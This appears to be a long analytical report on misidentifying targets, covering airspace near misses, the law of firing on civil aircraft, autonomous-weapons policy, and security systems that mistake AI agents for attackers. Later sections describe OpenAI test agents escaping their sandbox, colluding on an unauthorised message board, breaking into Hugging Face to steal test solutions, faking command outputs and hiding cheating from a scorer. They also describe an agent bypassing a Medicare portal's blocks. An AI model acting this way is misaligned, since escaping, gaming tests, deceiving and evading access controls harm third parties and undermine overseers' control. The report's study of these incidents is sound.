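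Accounts disagree about the weapon. *Fighter Nearly Fired on Light Plane, General Says* (Teige, 2026) reports that a fighter nearly fired, whereas European Pravda's *В Литве вспомнили, как едва не попали в самолет* (2026) reports that the weapons were on the ground. The difference affects what can be learned from the incident, because a fighter pilot who gets close can see the mistake, while a ground crew may need a camera or a call from air traffic control.

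The military has since worked with Oro navigacija, the country's air traffic control company, to close particular areas more quickly. This should prevent some near misses, because controllers can direct other aircraft away before anyone shoots. A closure helps an ultralight pilot only if he hears about it, and a pilot already in the wrong airspace may not be listening to the right frequency.

Some countries put more of the burden on the pilot. In June, a Russian state agency advised crews of slow, light aircraft in certain airspace to stay within one kilometre of their planned track because of action against drones, according to Interfax's *Росавиация выпустила рекомендации для безопасности полетов* (2026). It also advised them to give at least 30 minutes' notice of a change of route, which is hard when a sudden storm forces the change. In LRT's *Zapad drills prompt Lithuanian airspace restrictions*,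 which covers a 2025 closure that threatened glider flights, a man named Rupkus suggests a phone app that would identify and track registered aircraft. The app would be a cheap way for glider pilots to identify themselves. As with IFF, a missing signal would not prove that an aircraft was hostile, since phones lose coverage and run out of battery.

Lithuania was also considering whether to make firing easier. In October, a stray Ukrainian drone crossed from Poland and exploded. Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius then said the country would examine whether its forces could act on radar alone, without a pilot seeing the object, as Anews' *Lithuania seeks changes to NATO drone interception rules* (2026) reports. He had good reason, because cloud can hide a drone from a pilot. Vaikšnoras argued in November that radar was not enough, since a flock of birds could look like a drone, and that his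 forces would probably make mistakes again. He wanted cameras or fighters to check that the target was not someone lost in a balloon, an ultralight or a paraglider.

The near miss supports Vaikšnoras's view, because something other than the first radar label must have shown that the aircraft was an ultralight. Relaxing the rule also would not have solved the problem on the night of 11 November, when NATO fighter pilots identified a drone from Belarus but failed to shoot it down. One of their missiles missed, and its debris fell in northern Lithuania.

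## Legal duties before firing and responsibility afterwards

Air law protects civil aircraft in flight, mainly in peacetime. An ultralight pilot who strays into a closed zone in peacetime has broken the airspace rules, but that alone gives nobody the right to shoot him down. Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict governs what the parties may attack and how they must check their targets.

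### The peacetime rule for civil aircraft

In May 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, ICAO's member states adopted Article 3 bis as an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It came into force in October 1998. States must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board during an interception. If an aircraft enters a state's airspace without permission, the state may order it to land and the pilot must obey, but the article gives no right to fire if the pilot refuses.

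The article leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers think this would allow a state to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to hit a city. In 2006, however, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law permitting this because it violated the innocent passengers' right to life and human dignity.

The convention also preserves warring states' freedom of action, so it was disputed whether Article 3 bis still protected a foreign airliner flying over a war zone. In 2025, the ICAO Council applied the article to Flight 17.

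### Verification and doubt in an armed conflict

Under Additional Protocol I, anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When in doubt about an object that civilians normally use, such as a house or school, the attacker must presume it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify still binds it as customary law.

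Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable at the time, given the information, time and equipment available. There is no fixed list of checks. A commander who relies on intelligence reports must still assess how reliable they are. Journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from public sources, which suggests that the US military could feasibly have done so too.

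These detailed duties apply to attacks that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, the protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions", apparently a weaker standard. A non-binding 2009 manual on air warfare, written by experts convened at Harvard, largely closes the gap. It calls for forces to verify an aircraft's status by the best means available, including visual identification, radio replies, IFF and air traffic control information, and to presume that an airliner is civilian if there is doubt.

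### The naval rules

The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, another non-binding expert text, covers war at sea. A merchant ship is a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective by, for example, laying mines, sailing in an enemy convoy or carrying enemy troops. Switching off a transponder is not among the acts the manual lists. Warships may stop and search neutral merchant ships that they reasonably suspect of carrying contraband, and may attack one that "intentionally and clearly" refuses to stop after a warning, a condition that is not met if the crew never heard the warning.

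Airliners have more protection. Even if one is helping the enemy's military action, a warship may attack it only if the warship cannot divert or otherwise control the aircraft, the circumstances are grave enough, and the expected civilian deaths are not disproportionate. Under the manual, notices to pilots near naval operations should also include the radio frequencies to monitor.

In peacetime, a naval crew may defend their ship, but stopping a suspected smuggler is law enforcement. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in the *Saiga* tanker case that a patrol ship may use force only as a last resort, after signals and warnings. The US administration says this law does not limit its strikes on alleged drug boats because it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many lawyers reject that claim. If they are right, even correctly identified smugglers were not lawful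 targets.

### How certain an attacker must be

No treaty specifies how likely it must be that a target is military before it can be attacked. In 2003, the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker must reasonably believe, from the information available, that an object is a military objective. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it stated that the presumption of civilian status for people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect troops. Until 2023, the US military's law of war manual stated that the law did not presume civilian status. Under the current manual, commanders must presume it unless the available information indicates a military objective.

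Some lawyers prefer a sliding scale. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty required should depend on the target's military value and the harm a mistake would cause. This approach resembles the firing threshold calculated earlier.

Suppose a classifier labels a track "70% hostile". If the crew still have time for a radio call that could settle whether the track is hostile, firing without making it breaches the duty of precaution, however they interpret the number. The table assumes that the crew have no useful checks left and that the 70% is accurate.

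| Legal position | May the crew fire? |
|---|---|
| A reasonable belief that the target is more likely military than civilian is enough | Yes |
| The attacker must hold fire if substantial doubt remains | Probably not, unless the crew's own safety is at stake |
| The required certainty varies with the stakes | Perhaps, if a missile could hit the ship within seconds; no, if the crew can safely wait |
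| Peacetime rule under Article 3 bis | No, unless the state is acting in self-defence |

The rule of proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians near a military target with the military advantage. It does not resolve the crew's problem, which is that the target itself may be full of civilians.

The 70% may also be far too high if nobody has corrected the classifier's score for how rare attackers are. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify includes examining whether the AI system is reliable. The protocol does not mention software, but the argument follows fairly naturally from the duty to assess any other source of intelligence. A commander who does not know what the percentage means has not examined the system's reliability.

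### Whether a reasonable mistake is unlawful

Many military lawyers hold that an attacker who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian object for a military one has not violated the duty of distinction. Other lawyers think the state violates that duty whenever its forces deliberately fire at what turns out to be a civilian object, and that the mistake matters only when judging the person who fired. The second view is easier to defend under Article 3 bis, because it forbids using weapons against civil aircraft and does not mention what the attacker believed.

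Under human rights law, a state can be at fault even when its missile crew or soldiers made a reasonable mistake. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, who they wrongly believed were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly believed this for good reasons. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for errors in their intelligence.

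*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to Minab, asking whether the authorities knew, or should have known, that stale records could turn a school into a target. A former US intelligence analyst said in a documentary that his agency required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that the checks fell far behind and its leaders accepted the backlog. If he is right, the organisation that supplied the record acted unreasonably, even if an officer who approved the strike made a reasonable mistake.

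Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that fast, AI-assisted operations can change what counts as reasonable. They cite an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, a rate that would give one person reviewing them all 3.6 seconds for each. A military that chooses such a pace should not be able to argue that careful checking was infeasible, at least when only its own schedule required the hurry.

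Criminal liability is narrower, because the International Criminal Court can convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians only if it finds that the person intended to attack them. An honest belief that the target was military, even a careless one, usually defeats the charge.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons but excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them.

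An unintended engagement is, roughly, an attack that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. To reduce the risk of one, the Department of Defense requires:

- realistic tests against opponents who adapt
- weapons that stop or ask the operator for input if they cannot keep to the intended time and area
- controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing
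- monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests

The directive sets no maximum error rate in these provisions and leaves officials to set minimum standards of reliability. It lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so tests should include the crew. A test that measured only whether the Patriot's computer followed its criteria would have found no fault in how it classified the Tornado.

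Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that a person supervises are exempt from this review when they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks by objects such as missiles, but they must still meet testing requirements. Phalanx and Patriot appear to qualify when used this way, although both have killed people by mistake. The exemption makes some sense because these weapons have only seconds to react, but it depends on their intended targets.

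The Pentagon describes its directive on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2012 version contained no such requirement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an operator might exercise by deciding when to switch the weapon on.

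In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It holds commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but that passage does not mention civilians abroad. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that military doctrine revised in April anticipates AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

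The US military may not always follow its own AI policies. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The requirements for four projects did not match the Pentagon's separate guidelines on responsible AI. The office reviewed only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage.

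Officials are under particular pressure to approve the use of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that they must record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction". Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the department's announcement. The new policy does not change the rules for firing. But the announcement mentions no matching record of the risk to airliners when an official approves a weapon, so the risk of missing a hostile drone is documented more carefully than the risk of misidentifying a harmless aircraft.

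### The UN talks after November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

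Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot bind any state to a treaty.

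The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A treaty with these rules might limit an automatic missile battery. It would have done little to protect Flight 655, because a captain decided to fire, and it might not cover software that only recommends targets.

### What followed the shootdowns

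| Flight | Main outcome | Money | What the state did not admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 655 | Settlement between the United States and Iran, 1996 | $61.8 million for families | Legal liability |
| 17 | ICAO Council and European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible, 2025 | Neither initial ruling set an amount | Any involvement |
| 752 | International cases against Iran; convictions in an Iranian court | Iran offered $150,000 per victim | That the shootdown was intentional |

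Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1989 over the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, and the two governments settled before the court ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and paid $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. It paid *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting a legal duty to pay. The total of $61.8 million implies that 164 of the 248 Iranian victims were wage earners.

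Some of the families also sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. A US appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. It held that the law barred claims arising from combat, including claims against the manufacturers for defective design. As a result, no court examined whether the displays had contributed to the deaths.

The ICAO Council decided in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law in the case of Flight 17. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between governments. Russia, which denies involvement, appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life, without having to determine whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile. The court thought the crew might have mistaken the airliner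 for a military aircraft, but found no sign of proper steps to verify the target. It postponed its decision on compensation.

In 2022, a Dutch court tried three men in their absence, convicted them of murder, sentenced them to life imprisonment and awarded the victims' relatives more than €16 million. The judges accepted that the men may have meant to destroy a military aircraft, but this was no defence because the separatists were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

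An Iranian court convicted ten members of the military in 2023 over the shooting down of Flight 752. The missile system's commander received at least ten years in prison and the others one to three. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the ICJ that year and to the ICAO Council in January 2024. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ. Neither body had decided the merits by the autumn of 2025.

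Canadian courts moved faster. After a 2021 ruling that the attack was probably intentional, an Ontario judge awarded C$107 million to the families of six victims, though they may not be able to collect it from Iran. In 2024, a court ruled that the airline had failed to show it was not negligent in letting the flight depart, which removed the usual cap on the compensation it owed.

### Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

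The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could commit what would otherwise be a war crime and no one could fairly be blamed for it. In his view, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It also chose to deploy the weapon, so it cannot transfer that responsibility to the software any more than to a faulty radar. The Pentagon accepts much of this in the statement quoted by NOTUS, which places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command.

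The argument is stronger for individuals. If Scharre's account of the F/A-18 is right, it is hard to find anyone who intended the attack. A commander can still be at fault for using a weapon he knew to be unreliable, or for leaving it on automatic. But careless deployment is much harder to prosecute as a war crime than deliberate killing. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly conclude that AI in targeting makes responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

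This problem is older than AI. No one was punished for Flight 655, although a human captain turned the firing key. Iran convicted the people around the launcher but not the senior officials who had kept the airspace open. Automation may help establish responsibility by recording what each person saw, as the tapes from the *Vincennes* did, and the 2023 directive requires data sources that staff can audit. The European Court was able to hold Russia responsible without knowing who fired, but to hold a commander responsible, a court would need records of what each person saw, and the government under suspicion usually controls them.

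## When other parties' defences take an AI agent for an attacker

An AI agent that looks things up or carries out tasks online has to use other people's computers. The security software protecting those computers must classify the agent as an ordinary visitor or an intruder, usually before a person reviews the activity. Like a warship's crew, the defenders can often detect activity long before they know who is behind it or what its purpose is.

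### How a network classifies a visitor

When a research agent asks a government website for hospital statistics, the site's defences can use five kinds of clue to judge whether it is an attacker. Each clue can lead them to mistake a harmless agent for an attacker or to miss a real one.

| Clue | How a harmless agent can look hostile | How an attacker can look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Declared identity: the name its software sends | It sends no name, or one the site doesn't know | It sends the name of an ordinary browser |
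| Internet address | It shares a cloud provider's address with an earlier attacker | It relays its requests through someone else's computer |
| Request pattern | It reads hundreds of pages in a few minutes | It reads slowly |
| Credentials, such as a password or access token | Its owner's token has expired | It uses a stolen token |
| Behaviour after entry | It retries a failed request in many different ways | It copies what the account's real owner does |

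The simplest defences compare these clues with fixed limits. A site that blocks any visitor requesting more than 60 pages a minute will stop an agent that reads 200 public tables in two minutes, but not a thief who takes one private file an hour. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of monitoring, in which AI keeps track of earlier events, retrieves more logs when something looks odd and can start containing an intruder almost at once. It might, for example, block the visitor's address or disconnect an affected machine from the network.

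If attackers are as rare among a site's visitors as they are among aircraft, most of the agents that even an accurate rule blocks will be harmless. To measure what share are harmless, the site's owner would have to investigate a sample of the blocked agents.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-driven attacks, worry more about missing attackers than about mistaking legitimate agents for them. They expect hostile agents to vary their methods and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies run. They recommend checking an agent's identity when it arrives, monitoring what it does once inside, and sharing alerts between organisations. Verifying an agent's identity would show whose it is but would not predict its behaviour.

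### Three different mistakes

A defender can label a harmless agent hostile. The defender can also detect a real intrusion but mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, or blame the wrong party.

Each of these mistakes takes different evidence to correct. A log of the visitor's actions may be enough to clear a harmless agent, but it seldom shows what the agent's owner intended, and the address in it may belong to someone whose computer the intruder was using.

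### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

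| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious internal activity to a test and let the test continue | |
| 5–7 July | Finds that agents have taken over an internal server, tightens controls and resumes testing | |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet and find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed there | |
| 11–13 July | Has not yet noticed the escape | Agents compromise part of its systems over a weekend |
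| 16 July | | Announces an attack by an autonomous agent system, says it does not know which model was behind it, and has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about agents in its own systems but sees no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks about them | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
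| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face used AI to sort its security alerts and correctly detected the attack from several signals combined. It also recognised that agents, not people, were carrying out the individual steps. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's announcement, did not identify the attacker.

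A developer had lost control of its own test, but Hugging Face had considered two other explanations, that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or that someone was running a freely downloadable model that had none. A classifier with no category for balloons likewise lacks the correct answer among its options. Hugging Face, however, avoided a wrong answer by stating that it did not know.

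Tracing the traffic back one step could also have led to the wrong party. The agents stored material in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI does not name. They also worked through a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. Neither the account's owner nor Modal's customer was involved in the test.

The two companies made the link by comparing their findings. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. The name alone would have been ambiguous, because OpenAI could have been another victim whose computers the attacker was using.

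OpenAI's staff had the opposite problem in June. They knew the suspicious activity came from their own test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. They were right about the source, but knowing it may have made the activity seem less dangerous than it was. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

Meanwhile, commercial AI services treated Hugging Face's staff as attackers, a false hostile classification during a real attack. The staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and the logs were full of real attack commands. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a person investigating an attack from a person carrying one out. This hindered Hugging Face, which had to run a downloadable model on its own computers instead.

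### Whether the intrusion was deliberate

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face, in its later reconstruction, similarly described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' reasoning. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that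 they could trick it. Others wanted particular solutions or credentials.

Even people who could read the agents' reasoning found several motives, and the main one differed slightly from the one Hugging Face had inferred. The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and how far the break-in extended. METR took no payment for the work.

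No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, so in that sense the intrusion was an accident. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. But Fortune goes too far when it says the AI did not know it was hacking. Greenblatt describes agents that spent days trying to hide their cheating from the scorer, and that faked the displayed results of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

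Hugging Face could not see any of this reasoning during the attack. It saw an intruder use other people's credentials to reach private data, as a thief would. People usually infer intent from conduct, but here the agents took each step purposefully even though the people responsible for them had not intended the result.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent began with a routine search for statistics, then got round the portal's blocks when it could not get certain information. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

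Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told it. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the access to the email. The table also includes dates from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 55 days |
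| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at Services Australia seeing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |

The longest delay came before OpenAI found the incident, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The staff had good reason to verify the message, since anyone can claim to write for OpenAI. A direct call to the government would have been easier to authenticate.

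If Services Australia had discovered the intrusion itself in July, it would have had little reason to suspect a company researching health spending, and would more naturally have suspected a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI had the evidence that could have corrected that mistake, but for at least the first part of the 84 days it did not know it had this evidence.

The government also looked into the agents' visits to three other Australian sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. That seems to clear the agents at two of the sites, those of a crime statistics bureau and a state health department. His account is less convincing for the third, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent tried and failed to get non-public data, according to Information Age's later timeline. A failed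 attempt would leave the agent with only public information, as Marles said, but it isn't normal use of a website.

### Recognising an attacker by its habits

Investigators often identify a group of hackers by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it carries out the steps of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists these habits for many known groups. Investigators who identify groups this way assume that each group's habits are distinctive and hard to copy.

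*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, could imitate five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. In 20 trials, the agents attacked two simulated networks, each defended by another AI agent. They compromised the business network in all ten attempts but failed in all ten against the military one. In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the agents' methods appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group they were imitating.

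The researchers conclude that an individual could now pass for a state's hackers. This goes further than the percentages do. They wrote the agents' instructions from the same catalogue that they used for scoring, so a high score partly shows that the agents followed instructions. Groups also share many methods, and an attack that matches 70% of one group's entry may match much of another's. The result would be more persuasive if experienced analysts, with their usual evidence, had named the wrong group. (The work is a preprint led by Alias Robotics, a security company that used its own software in the trials.)

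However, they also found that in eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents turned the same defensive tool against its owner, although none of the five profiles included this. An AI model may therefore show habits of its own even when it imitates someone else. An investigator who recognised them might identify the model, but would still not know who was using it.

Attackers were deliberately imitating other attackers before these agents existed. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers discovered that the clues were forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

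A company that provides an AI model can sometimes see more of an attack than the victim can. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. No provider could do this if the attackers ran a downloadable model on their own machines.

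An attacker could also hijack an innocent company's agent. The agent's address, credentials and declared identity would then all correctly lead to the company rather than the attacker. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, who heads the security firm Bugcrowd, predicts that such hijackings will become the most common form of attack. He sells protection against them, so his prediction deserves some caution.

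### How a wrong attribution between states could escalate

The following argument is hypothetical. Part of it comes from *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The paper points out that the threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect to be caught, and that AI could make some attacks very hard to trace or help to spread false evidence about who carried them out. It also warns that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

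A mistaken attribution could lead there in the following way:

1. A company loses control of a test, and its agents enter a foreign defence ministry's network.
2. The ministry's analysts trace the traffic to a computer in a rival state, which the agents used as a relay, or recognise methods associated with that state's hackers.
3. The two states are already in a crisis, so the analysts expect an attack and accept the match too readily.
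4. The ministry disables some of the rival's systems in return.
5. The rival's leaders know that they did nothing, and take this for an unprovoked attack.

Automated defences could shorten the time between these steps. The company that owns the agents might stop the process by coming forward, but it first has to know what they did. Hugging Face learned the truth about a week after the intrusion ended, and Australia after 84 days.

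Most mistakes would probably stop well before the fifth step. Governments often take weeks or months to name a culprit, can check technical evidence against other intelligence, and can choose not to accuse anyone. In the two 2026 cases, Hugging Face went to law enforcement and Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive. These were mild tests, however, because one victim was a company, the other was an American ally, and neither was expecting a war.

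### Uncrewed vehicles taken for threats

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to answer a fighter's signals, and those watching it may have no way to reach its operator. On 30 July 2026, South Korean forces detected an unidentified drone near Cheorwon, close to the North Korean border. They tracked it by radar and thermal camera, raised their counter-drone alert and messaged residents to take shelter. MiGFlug's *A US Drone Triggered a Korean Border Scare* (2026), which relies on Korean press reports, says that by several accounts the troops were prepared to shoot it down.

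About an hour later, the troops learned that the drone belonged to the US Marine Corps, which was training with South Korean marines. US forces had reportedly given notice of the flights, but the South Korean military said it had never formally approved them. Investigators thought that either nobody had passed the flight plan to the local units or the drone had strayed off course. North Korea has sent drones across this border before, so it was reasonable to suspect that this one was North Korean. Better sensors might have identified the type of drone sooner, but the troops mainly needed to know about the exercise.

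In February 2026, the US military reportedly used a laser to shoot down a drone in Texas that belonged to another US government agency, Customs and Border Protection.

A commander can reasonably fire at a small drone on weaker evidence than he would need against an airliner, because the drone carries nobody. His forces will also destroy more friendly drones as a result.

### Whether to treat every unauthorised entry as an attack

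Network defenders have good reason to treat every unauthorised entry as an attack. A stolen credential works whether a criminal or a confused AI agent took it. The victim can't establish the intruder's purpose in time, and if it made allowances for accidents, attackers would claim to have got in by accident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that defenders should guard against human and AI intruders in the same way, by giving each account as little access as possible, making credentials expire quickly and watching for accounts that behave oddly. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing who had attacked it, and it was right not to wait for OpenAI's explanation.

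The argument supports containment much better than punishment. By the threshold formula used earlier, if failing to stop an intruder is 99 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a visitor, blocking makes sense once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 1%. If retaliating against an innocent state is nine times as harmful as letting a guilty one go unpunished, retaliation requires a probability above 90% that the state is responsible, not just that an intrusion took place. Purpose also matters to the police. The Australian taskforce set up after the Medicare incident is considering whether anyone committed a crime, which may depend on what people at OpenAI knew.

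Containment can also harm bystanders. If Hugging Face had blocked every address belonging to Modal, it would have shut out innocent customers. An automatic rule could also cut off an agent that a hospital relies on to order supplies. Temporary blocks that a person can review would limit that harm without letting a real intruder stay inside.

Unauthorised entries are also not always obvious. The Medicare portal was open to the public, and the agent was entitled to request the published figures. Its access became unauthorised when it bypassed the blocks. Barring all agents from the start would have prevented the intrusion, but it would also have kept out those that wanted only the public statistics.

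## How AI agents can identify themselves and be traced

When an AI agent visits a website, the site usually has no reliable way to find out whose it is. Engineers have proposed ways for honest agents to identify themselves, and researchers have proposed a way to trace agents that do not.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital's agent orders gloves from a wholesaler's website. Four kinds of evidence could connect the order to the hospital.

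| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A name the agent declares | Nothing by itself | Everything, since any program can send any name |
| A signed request | Somebody with a particular key signed it | Who runs the agent, and whether it means harm |
| A credential showing on whose behalf it acts | The hospital gave the agent certain permissions | Whether the agent is doing what the hospital wanted |
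| The AI provider's record | Which account the model was working for | Who was really using the account |

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft web standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposes that agents sign their requests cryptographically, because the names that senders declare and their internet addresses are unreliable evidence of who sent a request.

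The signature works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of its request, and sends the signature with the web address and an expiry time.
3. The wholesaler's server fetches the published key from that address and checks that it matches the signature.

A match proves that someone holding the secret key signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An attacker can publish a key at his own web address and sign every request correctly.

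An attacker might also reuse someone else's signature. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy can use it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the glove order would be, unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of the body. Agents can sign more of the request to prevent this, but the draft doesn't require them to.

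The draft does not cover permission to act for someone else, which login systems commonly handle with a token. The hospital would issue the token, which might allow the agent to spend up to $5,000 on supplies before Friday. The wholesaler can check that the token is genuine, but that check does not show whether the agent has understood its task or whether hidden instructions on a web page have redirected it.

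The fourth kind of evidence is the model provider's log. Many capable agents send everything they read to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can record each exchange along with its time and account. The provider does not see what the agent then does on other people's computers, and the wholesaler, which sees what the agent does on its site, does not see which provider account it uses.

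### Tracing an agent through its provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two views with "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that the agent reads and passes on to its model.

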